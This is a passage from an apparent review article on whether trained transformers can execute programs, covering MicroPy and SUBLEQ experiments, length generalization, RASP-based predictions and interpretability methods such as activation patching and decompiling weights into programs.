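Xu and colleagues compare their approach with 2024 work by Kaiying Hou and colleagues, who had transformers write out an algorithm as a series of small changes to a copied state. This let the models handle inputs much longer than those in training, but each task needed its own model. The MicroPy network instead learns the steps of the language once, and the procedure definitions in the prompt determine the task.

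### Zero errors in 224,708 steps

The test programs were ones that people had written to do something. The network made no errors on any of them:

| Task | Programs | Steps in all | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a string of bits | 9 | 2,250 | 422 |
| Flip a string of bits | 9 | 3,060 | 572 |
| Add two binary numbers | 9 | 12,753 | 2,365 |
| Multiply two binary numbers | 9 | 24,379 | 7,552 |
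| Check a solution to a logical formula | 36 | 10,015 | 628 |
| Search for a solution to a logical formula | 180 | 172,251 | 5,020 |
| Total | 252 | 224,708 | 7,552 |

The longest run is 59 times the training limit of 128 steps. The erasing makes it easier to run this far past the limit, because the network processes only the current state at each step. In these tests, that state took between 215 and 2,197 tokens. The network doesn't have to process longer texts than in training or keep count of the steps. Step 7,000 is difficult only if the state at that point is unlike the states in the training data.

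Single-step accuracy can be misleading when researchers supply the correct state before each step, as Zaremba and Sutskever did with the earlier digits. A perfect score removes this problem for the MicroPy network, which always picks its most likely token and so always produces the same output from the same input. If it gets every step right when given the correct state, it will also get every step right when given its own previous output, because that output is the correct state.

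Zero errors in a finite test are still compatible with a small error rate. If every step fails independently with probability p, the largest rate that would produce a clean test at least 5 percent of the time is given by

$$(1-p)^{224{,}708}=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{1}{75{,}000}$$

At that rate, a run as long as the longest multiplication would fail about one time in ten, and a run of a million steps would have about two chances in a million of finishing correctly. The test doesn't show whether the true rate is that high, far lower, or zero.

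The assumption of independence also favors the network. The 252 programs are six procedures, with their helpers, run on different inputs, and the search for solutions to logical formulas accounts for 77 percent of all steps. A loop goes through similar states, so if the network handles one round correctly, it will probably handle the next one too, and thousands of steps may be much weaker evidence than their number suggests. To judge whether a new procedure will work, it may be better to count procedures instead of steps. Six successes out of six, taken as a random sample, would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 percent for new procedures. That is probably too pessimistic, because new procedures would use many of the same operations as these six. Still, it shows why testing more varied programs would be more informative than running the same ones for longer.

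The inputs were also small. The numbers had at most ten bits and the formulas at most four variables and six clauses.

### How the interpreter fails

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues describe what happened when they trained other versions of the network on data with certain situations missing or rare. Those versions' failures give a better idea of what training had taught the network with the perfect score.

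In one case, a program had built up many pending changes to attributes, and the network had to merge two lists of them into one list of 52 entries, longer than anything it had written in training. It copied the first 107 tokens correctly, wrote obj182 instead of obj47, and then got the remaining 200 or so tokens right. It could have copied obj47 from the text just before, but that name wasn't among its ten most likely choices.

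The output was a valid list that named the wrong object, so nothing in it would have revealed the mistake. A conventional interpreter with a bug often crashes or produces obvious nonsense, but here the program would have continued with false data.

The other case involved procedures that take no arguments. Every procedure in the reduced training data had at least one. When a test program called a procedure without arguments, the network made seven mistakes in 3,544 steps, clustered around those calls, and the program failed. Code that goes through a list item by item usually handles an empty list without a special case, but the network had learned a rule that worked for the argument lists it had seen and didn't extend to an empty one.

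Xu and colleagues designed the language, so they foresaw both problems and covered them in the main network's training data. That network gets the same examples right, which supports their view that adding data can repair a gap in coverage. This also means that the network's generality depends on how well its designers anticipate what programs will do. Xu and colleagues say that its behaviour in situations their generator doesn't produce remains unmeasured.

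### Applying the first three tests

Both networks pass the first test, which requires fixed weights to run programs given as input. The SUBLEQ network reads its program from the memory cells, and the MicroPy network reads procedure definitions from its prompt. The surrounding software matters more in MicroPy, because it deletes text as well as passing it back. But the deletion rule only looks for markers that the network writes. The rule is the same for every program and doesn't specify what "if" means or how to look up a variable.

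The software makes the network's job much easier by erasing outdated text. Xu and colleagues compared the lengths of the texts with and without erasing, and found that without it, many of the test programs would have outgrown the 4,096-token window before they finished. The network would also have had to find the current values among a growing number of outdated ones, a search that takes up most of the layers in the hand-set constructions. The experiment shows that training can produce the part of an interpreter that performs the next step, when separate software erases what is no longer needed.

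The second test is whether the network, rather than the encoding, does the computation, and both networks pass it fairly comfortably. One byte per memory cell is about as simple as an encoding can be. MicroPy's encoding is more elaborate because software first splits nested expressions into numbered pieces, which is parsing that an ordinary interpreter would do itself. The network still has to determine the order of the steps and compute the result of each one. Neither encoding depends on fitting anything to a frozen network afterwards, unlike the codebook that made random networks universal, and both systems would produce noise if their weights were untrained.

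However, the MicroPy network can only continue texts laid out exactly like those in its training, and its fixed vocabulary has a limited supply of names for objects and attributes. Many of the format's conventions are hard to reproduce even from a full description. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the source code of MicroPy and asked it to predict 996 steps from the test programs. Opus wrote its own simulator in Python and matched 72.6 percent of the steps exactly. The errors came from places where the simulator departed from MicroPy's rules. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the result is weak evidence of how well Opus reasons, since it could easily have solved the underlying problems with ordinary tools.

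The evidence on the third test, which covers unseen programs and longer runs, is good within a narrow range. The SUBLEQ network ran programs whose complete executions it had never seen, but it was slightly unreliable, and the machine it simulates is tiny. The MicroPy network made no errors on six new procedures or on runs far longer than any in training.

Neither result shows whether the network could solve larger problems if it had more memory, as a laptop can. The SUBLEQ network has 33 positions and would almost certainly need retraining to handle more. The MicroPy network can't run a program whose unfinished work exceeds 4,096 tokens, and nobody has tested whether its weights would still work in a longer window. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) proposes combining PENCIL's erasing with a separate memory that the model can access, which would move some of the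 unfinished work out of the text.

Xu and colleagues trained their main network only once, from one random starting point. Networks trained on the same data from different starting points sometimes generalize differently, so repeating the training a few times would show whether the perfect score is typical. The researchers didn't search for favourable settings, and they used the final version of the network rather than picking the best one, which makes a lucky result less likely. The SUBLEQ network, by contrast, took many failed attempts and a good deal of human steering.

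### Learning from an interpreter that already exists

In both experiments, a conventional interpreter produced the correct next step for every training example. People had already decided how the machine represents its state, which steps it takes and in what order. The networks learned those rules from examples, which is an achievement given that two earlier attempts at SUBLEQ failed. But they didn't have to invent an interpreter, and neither learned to do anything else. The results therefore don't show that a general computer would arise in a network trained for another purpose, such as predicting ordinary text.

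In *Neural Computers*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained video models with much less information about the machine, using only screen recordings and no access to the programs' variables or memory. Their long-term goal is a single network that handles processing, memory, input and output, which they call a completely neural computer. It would have to be Turing-complete, accept any program, behave consistently until someone reprograms it, and offer advantages over conventional machines.

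The prototypes are far from that. One of them receives the first image of a text terminal and a description of what the user types, and generates the rest as video. It learned to draw readable terminals with plausible colours and scrolling, and got 54 percent of the characters right. But it displayed the correct answer to only 4 percent of simple arithmetic problems. The video model it started from scored 0 percent, Google's Veo 3.1 scored 2 percent, and OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 71 percent. Zhuge and colleagues could only guess why Sora 2 scored so much higher.

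Rewriting the prompts raised the prototype's score from 4 to 83 percent with no change to the network. The new prompts could include the answer, and about half of the arithmetic descriptions in the training data also included answers. Zhuge and colleagues conclude that the model had become good at drawing the answers it was given, and they don't count the improvement as evidence that the network itself can do arithmetic.

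Training on the cleaner of the two terminal datasets took about 7,000 GPU-hours, roughly five times as much as MicroPy's week on eight GPUs. Much of that compute went into drawing pixels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the intermediate states. Training the same transformer on the same programs, with and without those states, would be a fairer comparison.

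## What training finds when the steps are not supplied

Unlike the SUBLEQ and MicroPy data, most training data don't show every step. A textbook may give a problem and its answer without the working, and a log may record a program's output but not the program. A network trained on such data can reach the answers by any method its layers can carry out.

### Shortcuts to automata

A finite-state automaton processes a string one symbol at a time, but a transformer with a dozen layers can't make 100 sequential updates in one forward pass. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) examined what it learns instead. They trained networks with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of 100 symbols. The network had to give the automaton's state after every symbol in one pass, without reading its own earlier answers. With enough layers, the best of 20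 runs reached more than 99 percent accuracy on new strings for every automaton.

These solutions are shortcuts because they need far fewer layers than the string has symbols. One kind of shortcut exists for every automaton. The network turns each symbol into a small table that maps the old state to the new one, then repeatedly merges neighbouring tables in pairs. For parity, a 0 means "keep the state" and a 1 means "switch it", so two switches merge into "keep". Seven rounds of merging are enough for 100 symbols.

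A shorter shortcut for parity is to count the 1s and take the remainder after dividing by two. Attention can do the counting because it averages over the string, and a feed-forward layer can then map the count to odd or even. But that layer may only memorize which counts are odd. A random string of 100 bits almost always has between 35 and 65 ones, so training on such strings would almost never include one with 80.

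The trained networks failed in this way. Their accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from one half, and fell sharply on strings longer than those in training. A recurrent network made no errors in either test. Liu and colleagues treat the pattern as evidence, though not proof, that their transformers were counting.

The transformers Liu's team trained did learn parity at the trained length, which Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers had failed to do, possibly because Liu's team supplied the correct state after every symbol as a training target. When the team hid many of these states for a harder automaton, the transformers sometimes found no good solution, while the recurrent network still did. When the team had transformers write down each state and attend mainly to recent tokens, they learned the symbol-by-symbol procedure instead of the shortcut, and it worked on longer strings.

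Training can also find a fully general solution that differs from the one theorists write down. The task MAJORITY asks whether a string has more 1s than 0s. In the textbook construction, attention weights every token equally to compute the share of 1s, which the network compares with one half. Small networks with one layer and one attention head, trained on 11-bit strings, never learned this construction. In all ten runs, each token learned to give tokens of its own kind an attention score about 1.1 higher than tokens of the other kind. This slightly exaggerates the majority. In a string with 60 percent 1s, about 62 percent of attention goes to 1s, averaged over all tokens. The networks classified 301-bit strings without error.

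### The globality barrier

In both parity and MAJORITY, the number of 1s determines the answer, but many problems have no such summary. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the cycle task. The input lists the links of a network that forms either one ring of 2n nodes or two separate rings of n nodes, and the question is whether two marked nodes are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so a learner that considers fewer than n links at a time gets no information about the answer. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for n = 7 in 100,000 updates, each with 512 new examples. Models with 25 and 85 million parameters also needed much more training as n grew.

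Abbe and his co-authors define the globality degree of a task as the smallest number k of input tokens that, together with a tally of how often each token occurs, reveal something about the answer. If X is the input, Y the answer, S a set of k positions and P̂ the tally, the condition is

$$I\big(X[S],\hat P_X;\,Y\big)=n^{-O(1)}$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much the tokens and the tally reveal about the answer. The right-hand side allows this information to shrink as the input gets longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The definition includes the tally because attention can count easily. Parity of a whole string therefore has a globality of zero. Parity of k particular bits out of n has a globality of k, as long as k is at most n/2, because any k − 1 of those bits reveal nothing.

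Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer with random starting weights can efficiently learn to do better than guessing on a task only if the task's globality stays constant as the input grows. They proved, under some technical assumptions, that training fails on one version of the cycle task. A hand-built transformer could solve the same task with enough layers or written steps.

The team proved a similar negative result for networks that can write a chain of thought but get no training on what to write in it. The task becomes easy if the training data include suitable steps. For parity of k bits, the network can write the running parity after each relevant bit, so each new token depends on only two earlier ones. For the cycle task, it can follow the ring from one marked node and write down each node it passes. If it returns to the start without meeting the other marked node, the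 two aren't connected.

Even then, the network may learn the length of the examples along with the procedure. In one test with 24 nodes, a network trained on walks of 6 steps was perfect at that length but failed on walks of 12. The researchers fixed this by hiding everything except the question and the latest state, and by renumbering the positions so that every step looked like the first. With this "inductive scratchpad", networks trained on parity for up to 30 bits worked on 50 to 55 bits. For addition, training on up to 10 digits carried over to 18, and with a less natural input format, training on 4 digits carried over to 26. The erasing in MicroPy follows the same principle.

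### The RASP conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a way to predict which tasks carry over to longer inputs. It uses a version of RASP that they restricted to operations that seem easy to learn. A program may compare two positions or step to the next one, for example, but may not calculate with positions in any other way. According to their conjecture, a transformer is likely to work on longer inputs under three conditions:

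- A single transformer can represent the correct next-token rule for inputs of every length.
- The rule has a simple program in the restricted language.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

For copying, the prediction depends on whether tokens repeat. If all the tokens in a string differ, an induction head can copy it, because the current token occurs only once in the original. Networks trained on strings of up to 40 such tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly. If the string consists only of a's and b's, the current token occurs in many places, and the network has to keep track of its exact position. Networks failed to copy strings of this kind that were longer than those in training. The third condition matters too. A network trained to count from one number to another did so correctly far beyond the training length, but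 only if the training sequences varied in length.

Parity has no simple program without written steps, and the networks did no better than chance on strings five or more tokens longer than in training. Zhou and colleagues then labelled each bit with a letter and had the network write the running parity at every 1, with + for even and − for odd:

```
input      a 0  b 0  c 1  d 1  e 0
written    +  c −  d +
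```

Most runs now handled 50-bit strings perfectly once the training strings were longer than about 35 bits. But steps that look sensible to a person don't always help. One scratchpad made the networks worse at finding the most common symbol in a string, because its steps had no short RASP program even though the task itself did.

The conjecture can hold even if trained weights don't resemble a compiled RASP program. Its predictions of success are firmer than its predictions of failure, because people can write out a short program but can rarely prove that none exists.

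A different architecture can reduce the need for written steps. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes transformers that repeat their layers more times on harder problems. They learned from final answers alone and outperformed the standard approaches on longer copying, parity and addition problems. Training still provided some information about the procedure, since the number of repetitions depended on the problem's difficulty.

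### Written steps and longer runs

If training does supply the steps, the remaining question is how far the procedure extends. An early attempt at a format for any algorithm came from Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*. Each line of their scratchpad updates a copy of the previous one. Here is their addition of 4324 and 139, where a letter marks the digit in use (a for 0, b for 1 and so on) and the parentheses hold the carry and the result so far:

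```
4324+139
432e+13j    (1,3)       4 + 9 = 13
43c+1d      (0,63)      2 + 3 + 1 = 6
4d+b        (0,463)     3 + 1 = 4
e+^         (0,4463)    4 + nothing = 4
4463
```

After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the network added 100-digit numbers with 98 percent accuracy and multiplied them by one- or three-digit numbers with 97 percent accuracy. Restricting some attention heads to the last few tokens made copying more reliable. The team also trained networks on ten random Turing machines with 5 states and 15 symbols. These networks were almost perfect on tapes two to three times as long as those in training, but each handled only one machine and was tested on only one step at a time. The MicroPy network has since improved on both limitations.

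Jiang and colleagues provided a theoretical guarantee to go with such experiments. They proved that softmax transformers are Turing-complete even if one admits only procedures that a learner could extend from short inputs to longer ones. Their construction simulates a counter machine, which has a finite set of states and a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Each written token names one move of the machine. To decide whether a string has an even number of a's, the machine repeatedly subtracts 2 from that number, and the transformer follows this rule:

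$$\text{left}=\#(\texttt{a})-2\cdot\#(\text{subtract})$$

It writes "subtract" while this number is positive and "accept" when it is zero. With four a's, it writes "subtract" twice and accepts. With five, the number goes from 1 to −1, where no rule applies, and the string fails. The network only has to count tokens, so it never needs to find the latest write to a cell.

Counting ignores order, and without information about positions this method can't even recognize palindromes. Jiang's team therefore added a relative position encoding, which gives attention information about how positions relate to each other. The network first pads the text until its length, written in binary, encodes the input. This completes the proof, but an input of 100 letters would need more than 10³⁰ tokens.

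The guarantee also assumes that the training data includes the written steps for short inputs. An idealized learner chooses the simplest network that reproduces those steps, and once the training inputs reach a certain length, that network is correct on every input. The theorem therefore shows that this learner can extend a procedure it was given, but not that it can invent one. It also doesn't establish that gradient descent behaves like the idealized learner.

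The team trained LLaMA-style networks from scratch on five arithmetic tasks, including recognizing primes and checking multiplications. Training inputs had up to 100 symbols, and test inputs had up to 300. With numbers written as rows of identical letters, accuracy was at least 99.7 percent at every length. With binary numbers, accuracy was 100 percent when the networks used relative positions. Without relative positions, it was between 64 and 95 percent at the trained lengths and below 1 percent beyond them. These results support the prediction about which tasks need position information. They can't confirm the proof's padding scheme on long inputs, because no model could have written as many tokens as the scheme requires.

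Brösamle and Eckstein tested a much longer computation. They trained transformers to imitate a Sudoku solver that tries a digit, continues until it hits a contradiction, and then backtracks. Some networks kept their whole chain of thought. Others wrote a summary of the solver's state after every 512 tokens of work and continued from the summary alone.

Six layers were enough for the networks that summarized, but a network of the same size with a full chain of thought did badly on long runs, even though its training included runs of up to 16,384 tokens. Proofs that use a fixed number of layers and growing precision suggest fixing this with more precise numbers, whereas Brösamle and Eckstein's construction suggests a larger network. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, but adding two layers solved the problem. Longer training also helped a little.

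A larger network that used summarization was trained only on Sudoku puzzles needing at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96 percent of 10,000 random test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, each of which took between one and nine million tokens. If a single wrong token ruins a run, the 92 percent success rate implies roughly one error in 12 to 108 million tokens. Hard Sudokus take more steps than easy ones but no more memory, so each stretch of text resembled the training data. But the network ran only one algorithm, and its training data included all of that algorithm's steps.

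### Inferring a rule from its effects

Data that leave out a step may still contain evidence of it, because a wrong step leads to wrong results later. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) tested whether training can use such evidence. The model had to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. In this one, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and otherwise 0. The rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells, and Gray removed one entry from the training signal wherever it occurred.

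Guessing from similar patterns gives the wrong answer here. If the hidden pattern is 111, which produces a 1, the three closest patterns (011, 101 and 110) all produce a 0. Gray proved that several standard methods based on similarity must fail for this reason. A two-layer transformer recovered the missing entry in 8 of 80 runs. With longer training on the patterns that had failed at first, it succeeded in 47 of 60.

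The network predicted four steps in a row, using its predicted probabilities for each step as input to the next. A wrong value for the hidden entry spoiled later predictions that counted toward the loss, so training could trace the error back to that value. On a wider rule with 8 of 32 entries hidden, all ten runs succeeded with this method. Only one succeeded when the network rounded its predictions to 0 or 1 between steps, and none did when it predicted a single step.

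This is good evidence that training can fill a gap in a rule, but the title suggests more than that. The network saw seven of the eight entries directly, and the missing one had only two possible values. The proof also rules out similarity only between the raw patterns and leaves open similarity between the sums of their cells. Six of the eight patterns have the same number of 1s as two others, and when one of the six is hidden, those two always give the right answer. Attention computes sums easily, so a network could recover most of the hidden entries by comparing sums.

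Ordinary language-model training also differs from the successful setup because it supplies the correct earlier tokens at each position and doesn't send errors back through the model's own predictions. Gray used ordinary training in a second experiment, on chains of two operations such as AND followed by a shift. On four held-out pairs of operations, average accuracy ranged from 28 to 73 percent with the intermediate results and from 6 to 33 percent without them. But both operations in each pair had appeared in other pairs, so the experiment tested new combinations of familiar rules.

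### Learning from the output of random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, hid both the program and its steps. They fed random bits to a universal machine as programs, stopped each program after a limited number of steps, and trained networks to predict its output symbol by symbol. The ideal for this task is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter ones more weight. For a universal machine U, the weight of an output that begins with x is

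$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. If the shortest program behind some data has N bits, this method makes fewer than N errors and then predicts perfectly. No computer can carry it out in full, but a network with unlimited capacity and perfect training would approach it as the limits on the programs grew.

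Larger networks predicted better, and large transformers transferred some of what they had learned to other tasks. But predicting is a different skill from running a program, because the networks had to guess a rule from its output and could not be given a program to execute.

Real training only approximates the ideal, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out what the approximation can cost. Suppose a network's average loss is within η bits of the best possible, and a particular source of data has a share w of the training mixture. The network's total squared prediction error on that source is then at most of the order of

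$$\log\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}$$

The ideal predictor has only the first term. For a program of 30 bits, w is about 2⁻³⁰, so the first term is 30. If η is one hundredth of a bit, the second term is about ten million. But averaged over the whole mixture, the extra error is only of order η. A model can therefore have an excellent average score and still perform terribly on rare, complicated programs. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add synthetic data for important kinds of problem that are underrepresented in ordinary data.

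*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) uses synthetic computation to prepare models for language. It first trains them to predict cellular automata whose update rules are small neural networks, then trains them on text. In models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters, this reduced perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) by up to 6 percent and made training converge up to 1.6 times as fast. The gains appeared on web text, mathematics and code.

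*PRECOCIAL* (2026) searches for programs whose output makes good pretraining data. Programs optimized for the puzzles Blocksworld and Sokoban prepared models for language about as well as programs optimized for language. Programs optimized for the puzzles 8-puzzle and Countdown transferred less well.

Training on pure computation evidently teaches models something useful for text. This may be only useful attention patterns, such as copying and keeping track of earlier tokens. The cellular-automaton study found different attention behaviour in its pretrained models, which fits this explanation. Neither study tested whether the models could run a new program from a description.

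### Ordinary text

Text written by people contains calculations, proofs and programs, but writers leave out steps that readers can supply. The order of writing can also require a step that isn't written down. To write 381 + 619 = 1000 from left to right, a model must know before writing the first digit that a carry will pass through every column. Zhou and colleagues found that networks trained on random sums couldn't do this for chains of carries longer than those in training. They could when the answer started with the last digit, because each digit then depended on only a few nearby ones. More varied training eventually made the usual order work too, but the researchers had to deliberately make long carries common.

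Text pretraining should therefore teach real procedures where people write out small steps, and shortcuts where they give only the result. A model could still learn a general interpreter, since an interpreter also consists of small steps. But a typical code repository, unlike MicroPy's training data, doesn't record variables' values as programs run, so a model trained on it would have to infer most of the interpreter's rules from comments, tests and printed output. Mistakes on rare programs would also add little to the average loss, so training would do little to correct them.

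Most of the negative results concern small networks trained from random weights. A large language model has already learned steps from similar problems that it can use on a new one. Abbe and colleagues proved that a network can't learn useful intermediate steps for the cycle task from final answers alone, but a pretrained model may not need to, because people have often written down how to follow a chain of links.

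## Looking for the machine inside trained weights

A network can answer new questions correctly with a method that covers only part of the problem. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number in another base. For example, 500 in base 7 is 1313, so the digit for 7² is 3. The networks were right 99.83 percent of the time on unseen pairs of number and base. Darade and Thorat conclude that the networks hadn't just stored the answers, but this doesn't prove that the networks' method would work on numbers of any size. All the numbers were below 1,000, and a collection of partial rules might be enough for those. Finding out how a network gets its answers requires looking inside it.

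### Patching, pruning and decompiling

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, used activation patching on a 12-layer transformer that they had trained to look up variables in 17-line programs. Here is a shortened program, whose last line asks for the value of z:

```
c = 5
d = c
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

To see how the network reaches the answer, one can change the 8 to a 3, run both versions, and copy a single vector from the run with the 3 into the run with the 8. If the answer changes to 3, that vector was carrying the value. Repeating this for every position and layer shows the route the value takes. In this program, it moves from the 8 to the b in the line below, then to the q in the next line, and finally to the query. The route skips the first two lines, which, like many lines in the full programs, have nothing to do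 with the answer. Memorizing particular programs would not explain this behavior.

The trained network was more than 99.9 percent accurate on new programs, but early in training it mostly answered with a number from the first or second line. This crude method was right about 56 percent of the time because long chains tend to start near the top. The finished network still used this shortcut when a chain of two or more steps started on line 1, sending the number straight to the output in an early layer. It used the general procedure only where the shortcut failed. On chains of four steps, the researchers could trace the value only part of the way.

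Patching is more informative than probing, in which researchers train a small separate model to read a quantity from the network's vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. Researchers can also test what a component does by disabling it. Gray switched off one attention head in a network trained on chains of two operations. Accuracy on pairs of operations held out of training fell from 69 to 47 percent, but on familiar pairs it fell by only 1.7 percentage points. Apparently the head helps with new combinations, and the network has another way to answer the familiar ones.

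Pruning looks for a subset of components that is enough to produce the behaviour. A common method puts an adjustable gate on each connection and trains the gates, penalising open gates and changes in the output. The remaining connections form a circuit, but it may apply only to one kind of input. If a network copies a string by finding the current token's earlier occurrence, that occurrence could be anywhere, so the circuit has to include a connection to every position. A program can describe all of these connections in one line, and it applies to strings of any length. Decompiling therefore translates the weights into a program and then shortens it.

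### Automata in networks that write their steps

A small circuit is enough to run an automaton when the network writes down each state. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, worked out how two layers could do it and then found the same arrangement in trained networks. For the running parity of 1 0 1 1, the text looks like this:

```
position   1  2  3  4  5    6  7  8  9
token      1  0  1  1  end  1  1  0  1
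```

Suppose the network has written the first two states and is at position 7. The first attention layer finds the end marker and fetches its position, 5. The feed-forward layer computes 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, so the next input is the third. The second attention layer fetches the 1 at position 3, and the last feed-forward layer combines it with the latest state, also 1, to get 0.

The attention in this circuit, which the researchers call an iteration head, does the same thing whatever the task. Only the last feed-forward layer contains the rule. Cabannes and colleagues confirmed this by training a network to copy strings and then retraining just that layer on parity, which gave 100 percent accuracy. The circuit separates a reusable loop from a replaceable rule, as a computer does. However, changing the rule takes more training because it is stored in the weights, whereas an interpreter would read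 it from the prompt.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) examined a much larger rule in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*. Their network reads a list of rearrangements of five objects and writes the combined rearrangement after each one. They used the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, so the rule covers 3,600 combinations of 60 states and 60 inputs.

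Patching showed that the model computes the next state mostly in its feed-forward layers. The first one processes the current input, and the last few produce the next state from activations at the position of the most recently written state. The last of the 12 layers contributed 72 percent of the increase in the correct state's score.

Each state is the result of exactly 60 of the 3,600 combinations, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether individual neurons became active on the combinations that lead to one particular state. They matched 90.0 percent of the neurons in the last layer to a state, 79.6 percent in the layer before it and 38.7 percent in the one before that. But only about 15.5 percent of the last layer's neurons responded to exactly the right 60 combinations, so the network relies on groups of neurons that together select the correct state. Two inputs activated almost the same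 neurons when they led to the same state, and almost entirely different neurons otherwise.

This is good evidence for a 60-state automaton. In one sense the network has memorized the rule table, because training can easily cover its 3,600 combinations, but it can apply the table to sequences it has never seen. In one test, the network handled sequences that mixed different types of rearrangement, even though each training sequence contained only one type.

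The researchers then introduced errors and gaps into the written steps. An error in any state before the latest had almost no effect, as expected of an automaton that needs only its current state. If the latest state was wrong, the next one was correct just 1.7 percent of the time. Training on texts with such errors raised this to 89.6 percent, possibly because the network learned to recover the true state from its internal vectors at earlier positions. When the training texts skipped some states at random, probes could read the next three states from the network's vectors before it had written any of them. The later states became readable in deeper layers, which suggests that the network had learned to take several steps in one pass.

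Longer sequences were a bigger problem. After training on sequences of up to 20 rearrangements, the network got 99 percent of sequences entirely right at length 20, 87 percent at length 22, 9 percent at length 25 and none at length 30. A recurrent network got every sequence right at all of these lengths. A transformer can therefore contain a correct rule table and still fail on longer sequences. The rule table is the same at step 25 as at step 5, so the fault may lie in how the transformer finds the next input.

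### Two algorithms for one task

A network that writes no steps has to combine all the rearrangements in one pass. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how language models learn to do this, mostly using Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. They trained the models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. Each rearrangement is written as a string of digits that give the new place of each object in turn, so 42315 swaps the first and fourth objects and turns ABCDE into DBCAE. Applying 12534 next gives DBAEC, the same result as applying 32514 to ABCDE.

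A network could apply the rearrangements one at a time, using a layer for each. It could also merge neighbours in pairs, then merge the results, and so on, which is the shortcut that Liu and colleagues had described for automata. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues used two inputs that differed only in the first rearrangement. They ran the altered input, restored the original internal values for the first few positions at one layer, and checked whether the original answer came back. For a sequence of eight, the two methods predict that this takes the following number of restored positions:

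| After layer | One at a time | Merging in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 |

With merging, position 2 holds the product of the first two rearrangements after one layer, position 4 holds the product of the first four after two layers, and position 8 holds everything after three. The researchers measured how much of the original answer returned by

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{altered}}}{d_{\text{original}}-d_{\text{altered}}}$$

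where d is the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the altered one. The result is 0 if patching has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the answer.

Some models showed the doubling pattern, while others had a large intermediate region where patching restored about half of the answer. The latter first compute whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible results, and use merging to determine the rest of the answer. If the altered input changes this parity, the last position already contains the wrong parity after a few layers, so restoring the earlier positions repairs everything except the parity.

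Other evidence supports this reading. In the models that used parity, probes could detect it in early layers, and some attention heads focused on rearrangements with an odd number of swaps, which no heads did in the other models. The parity models also tended to do worse on longer sequences, where they often got the parity right but the full answer wrong.

The same model could learn either algorithm depending only on the order of its training data. Training it on parity first pushed it toward the parity method. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn pure merging, untrained ones tended to learn the parity method, and GPT-2 models were split about evenly. Finding an algorithm in one network therefore doesn't establish which algorithm another network with the same design and task will learn.

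Li and colleagues found no sign that models apply the rearrangements one at a time. They note that their patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm, since a different mechanism could produce the same patterns.

### Turning weights into a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, convert an ordinary trained transformer into a program in D-RASP, a version of RASP that uses softmax attention. This is the reverse of what a compiler such as Tracr does.

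The first step rewrites the network without simplifying it. An attention head's matrices are hard to read because they act on vectors whose individual entries have no obvious meaning. Multiplying them by the matrices that encode tokens and positions turns them into tables with readable rows and columns. If E encodes tokens and Q and K produce a head's queries and keys, then

$$E^{\top}Q^{\top}K\,E$$

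is a table that gives, for every pair of tokens, how strongly one attends to the other. Similar tables cover pairs of positions and the two mixed cases. The program has a separate variable for each path information can take through the network, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. A one-layer network with four heads becomes 56 lines, and a four-layer network with four heads per layer becomes 16,201,616. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalization.

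The second step shortens the program. Trainable gates remove connections that don't affect the output, and simple operations from a library, such as "key equals query", replace learned tables where possible. Huang and colleagues accept a program if it gives the same answer as the network at every scored position on at least 90 percent of inputs, and they keep the shortest program that qualifies. For finding the most frequent character in a string, both the 56 lines and the 16 million lines shrank to three.

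They trained the networks on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested whether they still worked on 51 to 150. This turned out to matter a great deal for decompiling:

| | Worked on longer inputs | Failed on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | decompiled 8 of 8 | decompiled 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | decompiled 9 of 14 | decompiled 0 of 3 |

One of the successes concerns nested brackets, with "a" for an opening bracket, "b" for a closing one and a maximum depth of four. At each point the network has to say which symbols may come next. With its parts renamed, the program is:

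```
shares  = average(token)     # equal attention to every token so far
scores  = rule(shares)       # one score for each possible next symbol
allowed = scores > 0
```

The average gives the share of a's, b's and start markers in the text. Since there is always exactly one start marker, its share reveals how long the text is, and dividing by it turns the other shares back into counts:

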